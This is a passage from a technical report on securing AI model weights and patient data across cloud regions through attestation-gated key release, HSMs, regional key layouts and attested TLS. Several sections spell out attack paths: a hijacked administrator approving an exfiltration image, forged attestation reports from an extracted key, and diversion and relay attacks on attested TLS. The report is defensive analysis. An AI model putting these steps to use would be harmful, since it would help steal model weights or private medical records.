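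**Keys held outside the cloud** stay in an HSM run by the customer in its own building or by a third party. AWS calls this an external key store, Google offers Cloud External Key Manager, and Azure has a version in public preview. The cloud service sends the encrypted data key to the outside HSM, which decrypts it and sends it back. The customer can stop further decryption at any time by disconnecting the HSM. However, only the wrapping key stays outside the cloud. According to AWS's *External Key Store Proxy API Specification*, the AWS service using the data key briefly holds it unencrypted in memory.

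Azure's preview of external key management protects stored data and does not support every key operation, so it cannot replace attested release. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* recommends it only where regulation or a contract requires it, and describes its purpose as "not increasing baseline security". Microsoft has a commercial interest in that advice, but customers do lose access to their data if their HSM goes down.

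The company in the example would do better to run the whole release service, including the verifier, outside the cloud. The key would then go from the company's own HSM to the attested VM, and the provider would only carry messages it could not decrypt.

**A key broker in a TEE** runs inside a confidential VM itself and checks other workloads. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes one that the company built for its own product. The model owner gives the broker a key and a policy, and can then license a model to a customer without handing over readable weights.

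Confidential AI found that it could not tell its workloads apart by attestation alone. An attestation report covers a whole server node, which may run many containers that start after the node launches. Two containers on the same node therefore have identical attestation, and either could have fetched the other's secrets. The company had to add a separate identity for each workload, so that a container running the right image with different arguments does not get the key.

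A flaw in the chip's TEE could also expose both the broker and the workloads it checks. The broker loses the contents of its memory when it restarts, so something else has to store its secrets and release them to it.

| Arrangement | Who sets the release policy | Who else could obtain the model's key |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed keys | The company's cloud administrators | The provider, by changing its software or through a colluding quorum |
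| Customer-controlled HSM, Azure's Managed HSM | The company's HSM and identity administrators | Microsoft, by signing altered enclave code; a quorum of the company's key holders |
| Wrapping key outside the cloud, data key used by a cloud service | The company's cloud and HSM administrators | The cloud service that receives the data key |
| Whole release service outside the cloud | The company's own administrators | Anyone who can forge a report or subvert the attested VM |
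| Broker in a TEE | Whoever configures the broker | Anyone who can break the broker's TEE or software |

### Whoever edits the policy can obtain the weights

None of these arrangements protects the weights from anyone who can change the policy. An intruder who takes over a company administrator's login could build an image that copies the weights to an outside server, add the image's measurement to the approved list, and start the image in a confidential VM. The key service would receive a genuine report with an approved measurement and release the key, even with the HSM working correctly. The intruder could then restore the old list.

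People who are not on the list of policy administrators may have the same power. If the service accepts any image that the company's release team has signed, anyone with the signing key can approve an image. On Azure's Managed HSM, the company's Global Administrators, who run its accounts in Microsoft's identity service Entra, can also set access policies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a cloud provider's operators may be able to reconfigure security policies through its administrative interfaces, even if they cannot log in to a VM, and suggest restricting these interfaces too.

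One defence is to separate control of the keys from control of the servers. In NVIDIA's reference design, the key-release authority has no administrative access to the servers by default, and the platform's operators have no access to model keys. An intruder then has to compromise two accounts, one to approve a malicious image and another to run it.

Requiring several people to approve each policy change is stronger, but the security domain's quorum covers only recovery of the HSM. It does not stop a single authorised administrator from changing a policy. To prevent that, the company needs an approval process, such as the one Microsoft recommends for granting elevated access, and no administrator should keep a standing permission that bypasses it.

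Azure also lets a customer make a release policy permanently unchangeable by marking it as immutable, according to Microsoft's *KeyReleasePolicy interface*. This would have stopped the intruder from adding a measurement, but it may also shut out patched images. The company would then have to create a new wrapping key with a new policy and re-encrypt the data key under it. To do this, it would need either a VM that the old policy still admits or a backup of the data key. Anyone with access to that backup could decrypt the weights without attestation.

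An immutable release policy governs only the export of an HSM key. The key may also permit other operations, including ordinary decryption. An administrator who can use the HSM to decrypt the data key directly can obtain it without attestation, so the company has to disable direct decryption when it creates the HSM key.

Logs help the company catch what these controls miss. AWS CloudTrail records both the use and the management of KMS keys, and the company could set an alert for every policy edit and every key release to an unfamiliar measurement. The company should store the logs where the policy's administrators cannot alter them. An alert may come too late to prevent the theft of the weights, but the company would still learn of it.

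### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

Approval rules depend on the identity service, because Azure identifies an administrator by a signed login token. Someone who can forge tokens can impersonate the administrators who approve changes.

Attackers obtained that ability against Microsoft's email service in 2023. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in April 2024. The attackers, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and that the board linked to China, read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

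The group forged its tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign logins for consumer accounts. Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021, but it had stopped replacing these keys by hand after a replacement caused a major outage, and it had no automated way to replace them. A separate flaw made Microsoft's email service accept the consumer key for business and government accounts.

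Microsoft does not know how the group got the key. In September 2023 it suggested that the key had leaked in a *crash dump*, a copy of a program's memory saved after a failure. In March 2024 it acknowledged that it had never found a dump containing the key. The State Department, rather than Microsoft, detected the intrusion when it noticed unusual access in detailed mail logs, which at the time required a more expensive licence.

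The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The case shows that a provider with strong technology can leave a critical key in use for years and then fail to establish how it lost the key, although there is no evidence in the case that the group accessed customers' HSM keys.

In September 2024, Microsoft reported that its consumer and business identity services now generate, store and automatically replace their signing keys in Managed HSM, in both its public and US government clouds. In April 2025, it reported that it had moved the consumer signing service into confidential VMs and was moving the business one. It also gave more customers access to the detailed logs.

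Moving the signing service into a confidential VM matters as much as moving the signing keys into an HSM. An HSM stops an intruder from copying a key, but an intruder who controls the software authorized to use it can still get forged tokens signed. A confidential VM makes it harder for an intruder on the host to take over that software, though bugs in the software would still be exploitable.

### Trust in the HSM's maker

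An Azure customer relies on Marvell's hardware and firmware to keep Microsoft out of the customer's partitions on hardware security module (HSM) adapters that Microsoft owns. Customers can obtain cryptographic proof that the HSM generated a key, but someone with the manufacturer's signing secrets could forge that proof.

AWS KMS does not separate the HSM's maker from the cloud provider. AWS uses this HSM exclusively and issued the security policy for its certification, so the testing laboratory is the only independent check for a customer who distrusts AWS.

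A dishonest HSM maker could predict keys without building an obvious back door by weakening the random number generator. A company using the HSM can guard against this by generating a wrapping key itself and importing it, which AWS allows, but it must then keep its own copy safe. Importing does not help if the firmware leaks keys, because the HSM still handles the imported key in readable form.

The company could also avoid depending on one maker by splitting the data key. It would generate a random number as long as the key and combine the two so that neither the number nor the result alone reveals anything about the key. It would then protect each part with an HSM from a different maker, and the attested VM would need both parts to decrypt the weights. However, if either HSM service failed, no new server could start.

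## Arranging keys across regions

The company serves the same model from Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore, so it also has to decide which regions should hold the wrapping key and the data key. Cloud key services are regional by design. AWS isolates each region's key management service so that a fault in one cannot affect the others. This isolation becomes a problem when two regions share an encrypted file. Barking Iguana's *How to Share KMS Key Material Across Two Regions* explains that an AWS ciphertext includes the ID of the key that produced it, and that ID belongs to one region. If the company wraps the data key in Virginia and copies the result to Singapore, the HSMs there cannot decrypt it.

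*AI Security Priorities* suggests that the complexity of managing keys at scale may be one reason organisations don't run AI workloads this way.

### Four layouts

In each of these layouts, every region stores an encrypted copy of the weights, and a server must pass attestation before it receives the data key. If a key service fails, new servers cannot start, but running servers keep working because they already have the key.

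With **one home region**, the wrapping key exists only in Virginia. A new server in Frankfurt sends its attestation report there and gets back the encrypted data key. The company has one policy to maintain and one log to read, but when Virginia's key service is down, no server can start in any region.

Losing the home region permanently would be much worse. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that AWS cannot recover data that customers kept only in its Bahrain region, or only in one zone in the United Arab Emirates, after damage during the conflict with Iran. The damage in Bahrain spanned several zones, more than AWS had designed its regional services to withstand. If a disaster like this destroyed the only wrapping key, the encrypted weights in Frankfurt and Singapore would be intact but unreadable. The company would need a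 separate backup of the data key or the weights.

The provider copies one wrapping key to HSMs in all three regions. Frankfurt can then start servers without contacting Virginia, and its servers can call another region's key service if their own fails. But an attacker who gains use of the key in Singapore can decrypt every data key wrapped with it, including those from Frankfurt and Virginia.

**Separate wrapping keys, same data key.** Each region has its own wrapping key, and the company stores three copies of one data key, each wrapped with a different region's key. Some machine has to hold the data key in readable form to make the copies, so the company should make them on an offline computer or in an attested VM. An attacker with Singapore's wrapping key can't open anything wrapped only with Frankfurt's, but can still get the model's data key, which decrypts the weights stored in any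 of the three regions.

**Separate data keys and separately encrypted weights.** The company encrypts a separate copy of the weights for each of the three regions, each with its own data key, so no key has to cross a border. Singapore's data key can't decrypt Frankfurt's file, but both files contain the same model, so the benefit is mainly in recovery. The company can replace one region's data key by re-encrypting one file. Borrowing a key during an outage is harder, because a Frankfurt server that used Singapore's key service would also need Singapore's file, which may be hundreds of gigabytes.

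| Layout | What crosses borders, besides encrypted weights | What a failure of Virginia's key service stops | What an attacker controlling Singapore's servers and keys gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One home region, in Virginia | Attestation reports and the encrypted data key, whenever a server starts elsewhere | New servers in all regions | The weights |
| One wrapping key, replicated | The encrypted wrapping key | New servers in Virginia, unless they call another region | The weights, and use of a key that works on data from all regions |
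| Separate wrapping keys, same data key | The data key, encrypted, during set-up | New servers in Virginia, unless they call another region | The weights, and anything else wrapped in Singapore |
| Separate data keys and files | Nothing | New servers in Virginia, unless they also fetch another region's file | The weights, and anything else wrapped in Singapore |

In the home-region layout, the damage from an attack depends heavily on where it happens. An attacker who controls Virginia's key service can decrypt everything the company has wrapped there, for all three regions.

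The company can replicate the key for the weights across regions and still keep the key for user data in one region. If it stores the German hospital's past conversations, only servers in Frankfurt need to read them, so the key for those conversations can stay in Frankfurt.

### What AWS, Azure and Google provide

AWS offers *multi-Region keys*. The customer creates a primary key in one region and replicates it to others it selects. All copies have the same key ID and key material, so any of them can decrypt what another encrypted. The HSMs in different regions are on isolated networks, and a proxy service carries messages between them. AWS's *Replication process for multi-Region keys* describes the transfer, here from Virginia to Singapore:

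1. The HSM in Singapore generates a temporary key pair and sends the public key to Virginia.
2. The HSM in Virginia generates its own temporary pair. It combines its private key with Singapore's public key to derive a one-time encryption key.
3. Virginia encrypts the customer's key with the one-time key and sends the result to Singapore, along with its temporary public key.
4. Singapore derives the same one-time key from its own private key and Virginia's public key, and decrypts the customer's key.

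The HSMs sign every message, which prevents the proxy from substituting its own public key. The signatures and the temporary keys both use the P-384 curve, so an attacker who had recorded the exchange inside AWS's network could recover the wrapping key if that curve were broken. Customers who import their own key material avoid this exchange because they have to import it into each region themselves.

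AWS synchronises the key material and rotation settings, but each copy keeps its own policy and its own enabled or disabled state. If the company tightens the policy in Virginia, it has to make the same change in Frankfurt and Singapore. AWS's *Security considerations for multi-Region keys* advises customers to use multi-Region keys only when they need them, partly because doing so requires keeping policies consistent and reconciling logs across isolated regions. AWS does not support these keys in custom key stores, so a company that keeps its wrapping key in an external HSM through AWS's key store cannot use them.

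Replication also creates another route for an intruder. According to AWS's *Control access to multi-Region keys*, someone with permission to replicate a key and to create keys in the destination region can write the new copy's policy. An intruder with both permissions could put a copy in a fourth region under a policy that lets them use it. The company can guard against this by restricting replication to Frankfurt and Singapore. AWS allows only one copy of a key per region, so once both regions have a copy, the intruder cannot create another without first changing the restriction.

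Many AWS services do not benefit from the shared key. When Amazon's S3 storage service copies an encrypted file to another region, it decrypts the file's data key and wraps it again under the destination's key, even if the two wrapping keys are copies of each other. The company benefits from replicating the key if it encrypts the weights itself before storing them.

Azure copies more automatically, but to fewer regions. Microsoft's *Enable multi-region replication on Azure Key Vault Managed HSM* says that a customer can extend an HSM pool to one additional region, and that the two regions then share keys, roles and permissions. Both regions accept changes, and each change can take up to six minutes to reach the other. If one region fails, Azure directs requests to the other.

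This feature alone cannot cover Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore. For the third region, the company could restore a backup to another HSM. Microsoft says a restore copies the keys, their attributes and the role assignments as they were when the customer made the backup. The company would have to repeat any later changes by hand. The third HSM must also use the same security domain, the recovery package that the company's key holders control, because Microsoft provides no way to move keys between HSMs with different security domains.

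A Google Cloud customer must choose a key's location when creating it and cannot move or export the key afterwards. A regional key stays in one region. A multi-regional key is a single key with one access policy, stored in several data centres within a predefined area. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* recommends multi-regional keys over building one's own replication. It also explains that each location has its own HSM wrapping key, which encrypts customers' keys for storage, so a wrapping key stolen from one location could not decrypt keys stored in another.

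None of the predefined areas matches the company's three regions. Google Cloud lists one that spans three continents, but its data centres are in Iowa, Oklahoma, Belgium and Taiwan. With the "global" location, the customer cannot choose the data centres and has no guarantee about where the key material stays. Servers in all three regions could call either location, but neither guarantees a copy of the key in each of them. To place a copy in each region, the company could generate a key itself and import it into three regional locations, each with its own policy.

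Google's HSM options also vary by location, with dedicated HSMs in Northern Virginia and Frankfurt but only shared ones in Singapore. A company that required dedicated hardware for every copy of its key would have to leave Singapore out or send Singapore's requests elsewhere.

### How the risk adds up

Suppose that each region has a 1% chance per year of a compromise that exposes everything its servers decrypt, and that the regions are independent. Nobody has measured the true rate, so the 1% is only an illustration. Each region has a 99% chance of getting through the year safely. The chance that at least one of the three does not is

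1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

For five regions, it is 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.90%.

Separate keys do not lower this risk for the weights, because every region decrypts the same model and an attacker needs to compromise only one region. To reduce the risk, the company would have to make each region safer or serve its most valuable model from fewer regions.

Separate keys do help protect user data. If all three regions can use the key to the hospital's stored conversations, an attacker who compromises any one of them and obtains the encrypted files could read those conversations. The risk is then up to 2.97%. If only Frankfurt can use the key, the risk is 1%.

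These calculations assume that compromises in different regions are independent. That is unrealistic when the regions run the same chips and firmware, since an attack that works in Singapore will probably work in Frankfurt too. Regions can even share a VLEK, and a key extracted in one could then sign reports that the others accept.

In the next table, each region's risk stays at 1%, but we vary how much of that risk comes from a flaw that would compromise all three regions together.

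| Source of each region's 1% risk | At least one region compromised | All three compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Independent causes only | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Half independent, half shared | 1.99% | 0.50% |
| A shared flaw only | 1.00% | 1.00% |

If each region's own risk stays the same, shared flaws make it less likely that at least one region is compromised, because the regions tend to fail together instead of on separate occasions. This lowers the risk to the weights, which the company loses the first time any region is compromised. However, the chance of losing all three regions' user data rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, and separate keys do not prevent this.

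Using AMD chips in one region and Intel chips in another would therefore expose fewer users to a flaw in one vendor's chips, but it would also give someone trying to steal the weights two products to attack, and breaking either one would be enough.

### What an outage costs

A key service with 99.9% availability is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If it runs only in one home region, no new server can start in any region during that time.

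If each region instead relies on its own key service with the same availability, each still loses 8.8 hours a year. The outages would mostly fall at different times, so at least one region would be unable to start servers for about 26 hours a year, but all three would almost never be affected at once. If servers could also use a second region's key service when their own failed, both services would be down together for about 32 seconds a year (0.001² × 8,760 hours), assuming independent failures.

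The large providers promise more than 99.9% availability. In its *Key Management Service (KMS) Service Level Agreement*, AWS commits to 99.999% for each region, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Microsoft's figure for a replicated pair of HSM pools is 99.99%, or about 53 minutes. A 2025 copy of Google Cloud's agreement gives 99.99% for requests from service accounts and 99.95%, or about 4.4 hours, for requests directly from a customer's application. These agreements entitle customers to compensation when the provider misses the target, but they don't show how often that will happen.

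Shared software also undermines the estimate of 32 seconds. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on a June 2025 outage that began in Service Control, a system that checks policies and quotas. Google had introduced new code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, which never occurred during the rollout. When such a change later arrived with blank fields, Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds, and Service Control failed across regions. Google's key service checks with an internal version of Service Control before handling each request, so a similar fault could block keys in every region. One hour of such shared downtime per year would be more than a hundred times the estimated 32 seconds.

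Software faults also cause more large outages than attacks do. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limitations and cooling problems. The list includes a global Microsoft outage in November.

The company can reduce its dependence on any key service by keeping spare servers running with the model already loaded. These would take over traffic without requesting a key, but each spare is another machine with decrypted weights in memory.

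### Old machines in some regions

Cloud providers install new hardware in some regions before others. Azure, for instance, launched its Intel TDX machines in only two regions. Singapore might have an older AMD generation than Virginia, so the release policy would need a separate minimum version for each. Singapore might also have only Hopper GPUs, which lack Blackwell's encrypted links.

Firmware also differs between regions, because providers update their fleets gradually. Suppose the company has 100 servers in each of three regions when AMD fixes a serious firmware flaw. After a week, the provider has updated all the servers in Virginia, 80 in Frankfurt and 40 in Singapore. If the company then requires the new version everywhere and restarts its servers to enforce this, only 220 of the 300 can get the key, and Singapore loses 60% of its capacity.

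If the company accepts the old version in Singapore for a while, an attacker who can exploit the flaw could take the weights there, even though Virginia protects the same weights properly. The lowest minimum version set in any region is therefore effectively the minimum for every region that shares the model.

Whether an exception is reasonable depends on the flaw. If it lets a malicious host read a VM's memory or forge a report, the company should refuse the old machines and accept slower service. If the flaw only lets the host crash the VM, which it can do anyway, waiting adds little risk. Any exception should have an expiry date, because someone may forget to remove it.

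To soften the loss of capacity, the company could send Singapore's requests to the other regions where data-residency law allows it. It could also run a less valuable model on the outdated machines, with a separate wrapping key so that those machines never gain access to the main model.

Rejecting machines also reduces the spare capacity the company would need in an outage. In October 2026, a control fault prevented backup generators from starting in one of Google's London zones. The German storage magazine speicherguide.de reports in *Google Cloud* (2026) that overloaded fallback zones prolonged the disruption. If Virginia failed the week after AMD's fix, the company would have 120 acceptable servers left in the other two regions instead of 200.

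New guest firmware needs similar coordination. The company has to approve the firmware's hash in each region before the rollout reaches that region, and should remove the old hash once the rollout is complete, especially if the new release fixes a security flaw.

### Sending a policy change to every region

A company with regional key services needs a way to make each release policy change in every region and to notice if one fails, whereas with one home region it makes the change once. A company that runs its own release services could keep a single signed policy file with a version number and have each service report which version it is using. A service could also refuse to release keys if it has not confirmed its policy recently. Otherwise, an attacker could cut Singapore's service off from the network to keep it on an old policy that still accepts vulnerable firmware. But a genuine network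 failure would then also prevent new servers there from getting keys.

Companies often introduce risky changes in one region first, to limit the damage from a mistake. This works for changes that make the policy stricter. If a mistyped hash blocks every legitimate server in Singapore, the other regions keep working while the company corrects it. However, until those regions get the stricter policy, they remain exposed to whatever it was meant to stop.

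Introducing a more permissive policy in one region first does little to protect the weights. If the company mistakenly approves an attacker's image in Singapore alone, the attacker gets the complete model. Several people need to review any change that loosens the policy before it takes effect anywhere. If an attacker is already exploiting a measurement, the company should remove it everywhere at once, even at the risk of an outage.

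### Revoking a key does not clear memory

If the company discovers an intruder in Frankfurt, it can disable the wrapping key to stop further releases. On AWS it has to do this in each region. Disabling one copy of a multi-Region key has no effect on the others, as AWS's *How multi-Region keys work* explains, so Frankfurt's servers could otherwise still use the copy in Singapore.

When a key is disabled, the change also takes time to spread. On AWS, this usually takes less than a few seconds but can take several minutes, according to *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*. On Google Cloud, a disabled key version typically stays usable for up to a minute, and in exceptional cases for several hours, according to *Cloud KMS resource consistency*. Google recommends also removing the user's permission to use the key, which takes effect within seconds.

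None of this affects a server that already has the data key. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk. When a server attaches the disk, AWS's Nitro hardware obtains the disk's data key and keeps it. If the customer then disables the wrapping key, the server can still read and write to the disk. The Nitro hardware discards the data key only after someone detaches the disk, and the next attempt to attach it fails. According to AWS, a disk can stay in use for months without another call to the key service.

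The VM in Frankfurt has the data key in its memory and the model's decrypted weights on its GPUs, so it can keep answering requests without contacting the HSM again. To remove the key and weights, the company has to shut down the VM, and it relies on the provider to carry out that order.

The company could make the removal more automatic with a *lease*. Every hour, software in the VM would request permission from the release service to continue, and would erase the key and the weights if it received none. Because this software is part of the measured image, the company can check that it is present before releasing the key. But the hypervisor can pause a VM, so the software must also get the current time from a trusted source and check the lease when the VM resumes.

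Leases make running servers depend on the release service. With a one-hour lease and one home region, an outage in Virginia lasting longer than an hour would shut down the model on three continents. A 24-hour lease would keep servers running through most outages, but a server could also keep running for up to a day after the company revoked its access.

A lease works only while the software in the VM enforces it. An intruder who has taken over the VM can disable the timer, and one who has already copied the weights no longer needs the VM.

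## Where the machine is and which governments can reach it

Suppose the German hospital agrees to use the model only if its patient notes stay in Frankfurt. Attestation cannot enforce that condition. A report identifies a genuine chip, its firmware and the software it loaded, but the chip maker vouches for the chip before selling it and cannot know where the buyer will install it. The same chip would produce equally valid reports in Frankfurt, in Virginia or in a private home.

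The few clues to a machine's location, such as a VLEK signature or the zone hash in Google's Intel quotes, come from the cloud provider. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists location among the things a customer has to trust the provider for.

Location matters because a country's courts and police can act on machines inside its borders, and because someone left alone with a running server and the right tools can extract secrets from it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes an operator who produces valid attestations while secretly running the workload on hardware they physically control. The company knows which provider it rents from, but the hospital sees only a network connection.

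### How a connection can end at another machine

The hospital connects to the model over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. During the *handshake* that opens the connection, the server normally presents a certificate for its domain name and proves that it holds the matching private key. *Attested TLS* adds an attestation report to the handshake.

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed two such protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. In both protocols, the attestation report replaces the domain certificate. The client checks four things:

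- The report's signature leads back to the chip vendor.
- The measurement equals the reference value.
- The report contains a hash of the server's temporary public key.
- The server can sign the handshake with the matching private key.

None of these checks involves the server's name. In a *diversion attack*, someone who controls the routing sends the connection to a different machine that also passes them, such as the company's own server in Singapore, which runs the same image. The patient notes would leave Germany, and the hospital's software would still show a successful check.

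An attacker who has broken one machine can do more:

1. The attacker extracts the attestation key from a single server anywhere in the world.
2. They generate a TLS key pair and sign a false report that contains the expected measurement and a hash of their own public key.
3. They divert the hospital's connection to their own computer.
4. The client accepts the report, and the attacker reads the notes.

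The attack can succeed even if the Frankfurt server is secure, because it doesn't involve that server. Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues warned in 2025 that the protocol fails if the vendor has not yet revoked the certificate of even one compromised machine. Requiring newer firmware helps only after somebody discovers the flaw.

### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

In a second paper, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven methods against *relay attacks*, in which the attacker sits between the client and a genuine server and passes off the server's report as their own. They started from a model in which they had already repaired the diversion problem. Press coverage has conflated the two findings. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), for example, introduces the research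 as a study of diversion and then gives results for relay attacks.

Each method puts a value specific to the connection into the report's 64 bytes of user data, so a report from one connection should fail verification if it is used in another.

| What the report contains | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS random number | Meta's AI system, in an earlier version |
| A separate random number for attestation | No system named |
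| A value derived from the client's first message | No system named |
| The server's temporary public key | No system named |
| The attestation number and the derived value | No system named |
| The attestation number and the public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry consortium's prototype, Meta's updated specification |
| All three of these | Version 6 of the IETF draft |

All seven failed. If the report contains only the client's random number, the attacker forwards that number to a genuine server, gets back a genuine report and presents it to the client. The client then encrypts its data to the attacker.

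Including the server's public key stops this simple version, because the attacker cannot sign with the matching private key without stealing it. The catalogue entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-33697*, lists that theft as a condition of the attack. A bug in the VM's software could leak the key, and poor random numbers could make it guessable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had a flaw that made them return insufficiently random values while signalling success.

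This condition makes the finding less alarming than the headlines suggested, because a thief with a server's private key can also impersonate the server in ordinary TLS. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that one way of binding attestation to a connection has failed, while the hardware and attestation itself have not. Van Lare's company sells a competing design, but the published attacks support the distinction. Still, users adopt attested TLS to confirm that their data reaches a TEE, and a relay attack defeats that purpose.

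The entry rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 and covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, on AMD and Intel. Two more advisories in August rated other Cocos AI flaws 9.1. One of these flaws let the software accept an AMD report whose user data was empty, which removes any link between the report and the connection.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) followed the other systems until September. The consortium archived its prototype, and another vendor, Privasys, moved to a different protocol. By the researchers' own analysis, Contrast remained vulnerable, as did Meta's system, which processes WhatsApp messages for AI features. Their count of 14 published entries somewhat overstates how widespread the problem is, because three describe the same Cocos AI flaw and another concerns how Contrast checks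 container images.

### Repairing the protocol

To prevent diversion, the client must check the server's identity as well as its software. The IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026) recommends that attestation complement ordinary authentication instead of replacing it. The hospital would then require both a valid attestation report and a certificate for, say, the company's Frankfurt address.

That moves the problem to the certificate's private key. If a key service gives it to any VM with the right measurement, a compromised machine elsewhere can request it with a forged report. Sardar (2025), in *Standardization of Attested TLS Protocols*, proposes giving each physical machine a long-term key held in a secure chip. The company would then have to trust whoever installs those keys, which in a public cloud is the provider.

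Preventing relay attacks requires another fix. TLS derives the key for application data from every message up to the end of the server's part of the handshake. A report sent before then cannot be tied to that key because some of those messages do not exist yet. The best alternative that Sardar tested ties the report to the keys protecting the handshake, but not to those protecting the patient notes.

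*Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes attestation after the handshake. The client and server first set up an ordinary TLS connection. The client then sends a fresh value, and the server returns a report that covers both this value and secret material from the connection. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different secrets, so a report from one fails in the other.

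The delay creates a risk that an application will use the connection before attestation has succeeded. According to the IETF's *SEAT* minutes from November 2025, a participant, Paul Wouters, asked how to prevent this. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes one answer, a client-side gate that lets the client's first message through and holds everything after it until the attestation report has been checked. The gate releases the queue if the report passes and drops it otherwise. The server's reply arrives during the check.

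The IETF has not settled the matter. Its *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page lists new versions of two rival drafts from September 2026, one for attestation during the handshake and one for attestation after it. Both still carry their authors' names rather than the working group's. Sardar's group was still formally analysing its own proposal, so it has stronger evidence against the old designs than for the new one.

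### Proof of Cloud

Even a perfect protocol only connects the hospital to the right machine. It does not establish where the machine is. Rezabek and colleagues address this by combining the chip maker's evidence with evidence from the cloud provider. Their design relies on the TPM, the chip that records a computer's start-up software. On a rented physical server, it works as follows:

1. As the server starts, Intel hardware measures the firmware, bootloader and hypervisor and records the results in the physical TPM.
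2. The server's virtual TPM receives a signing key that works only if those records match an approved state.
3. When the confidential VM starts, its virtual TPM and Intel's TDX each record its start-up software separately.
4. The verifier obtains an Intel quote and a TPM quote. It checks that their records agree, that the Intel quote vouches for the TPM's signing key, and that the provider has certified the TPM.

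The cross-checks guard against an attacker who runs the VM in a garage and pairs its Intel quote with a TPM quote from a real data centre. Matching firmware records would not be enough, because many VMs use the same firmware.

The researchers built the system on Google Cloud's physical Intel servers and proved in a formal model that it withstands malicious host software. It does not yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which has no registers for later start-up stages. It also does not work where the provider inserts a paravisor, because the two sets of records then cover different components.

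The customer must now also trust the TPM, the provider's certificates and the physical security of its buildings. In an ordinary rented VM, the TPM is virtual and also depends on the provider's hypervisor. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose more in reputation and revenue from tampering with its own servers than it could gain. This argument is reasonable when the provider acts freely, but much weaker when it acts under a secret government order, because the provider did not choose to tamper and does not expect customers to find out.

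### TEE Anchor

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) drops the TPM and uses the unique ID that each chip already has. The organisation that manages a server extracts this ID from evidence signed by the chip vendor and issues its own certificate for the ID. A verifier later performs ordinary attestation and checks that the chip ID in the evidence matches the one in the organisation's certificate.

Reports forged with an attestation key stolen from a server at home fail the comparison, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to that server's ID. The organisation can also revoke its own certificate for a machine without waiting for AMD or Intel.

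Sakurai found that verification on Intel TDX took 5.2 milliseconds longer than ordinary verification, a 36% increase, and that registering a machine, which happens once, took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds. By comparison, Sakurai cites about 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM quote in Proof of Cloud and 550 for a physical one. These delays don't matter when a server is about to spend seconds loading a model, but a hospital that opens many short connections might notice 300 milliseconds on each.

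The certificate proves who manages a chip but does not show where the chip is. If the provider issues certificates for its whole fleet, a server in Singapore passes the check just as one in Frankfurt does. A provider could issue separate certificates for each region, but the hospital would then rely on the provider to revoke a server's certificate whenever the server moves. Diversion to a well-guarded server in Singapore would breach a hospital contract that names Frankfurt, although Sakurai argues that diversion is harmful only if it leads to a machine open to physical attack.

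The scheme also needs an accurate list of chips. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues report that participants in the IETF working group have asked how a verifier would obtain legitimate chip IDs. The company could sign the IDs of the machines it rents, but it has never seen the machines, so only the provider can vouch for where they are.

| Remedy | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
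| AMD's VLEK | AMD and the cloud provider | AMD chips of enrolled providers |
| Proof of Cloud | The provider, through TPM certificates | Intel TDX without a paravisor |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages the machine | Intel and AMD, and Arm in emulation |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel chips |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations that share a registry | Machines that the members have registered |

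The alliance is separate from the design by Rezabek and colleagues. According to Sakurai, its members can inspect machines in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags to them, and a majority must approve each entry. This is the only arrangement in the table that does not rely on claims by the machine's owner or manager, but the provider must let outsiders in, and it is costly to run for a large fleet.

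### Jurisdiction follows the company as well as the server

US courts can still reach a server that has been proven to be in Frankfurt. The CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018, applies to communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction. The US government can use a warrant or other legal process to require them to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The law ended a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are American, so the law can apply to data on their servers in Frankfurt just as it does in Virginia.

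German authorities can reach the same server because it is in Germany, by searching the building or serving an order on the local operator. Singaporean authorities can do the same with the servers in Singapore. If the company falls under US jurisdiction and its software logs the hospital's notes, US investigators can demand the logs directly from the company, and the TEE does not prevent this.

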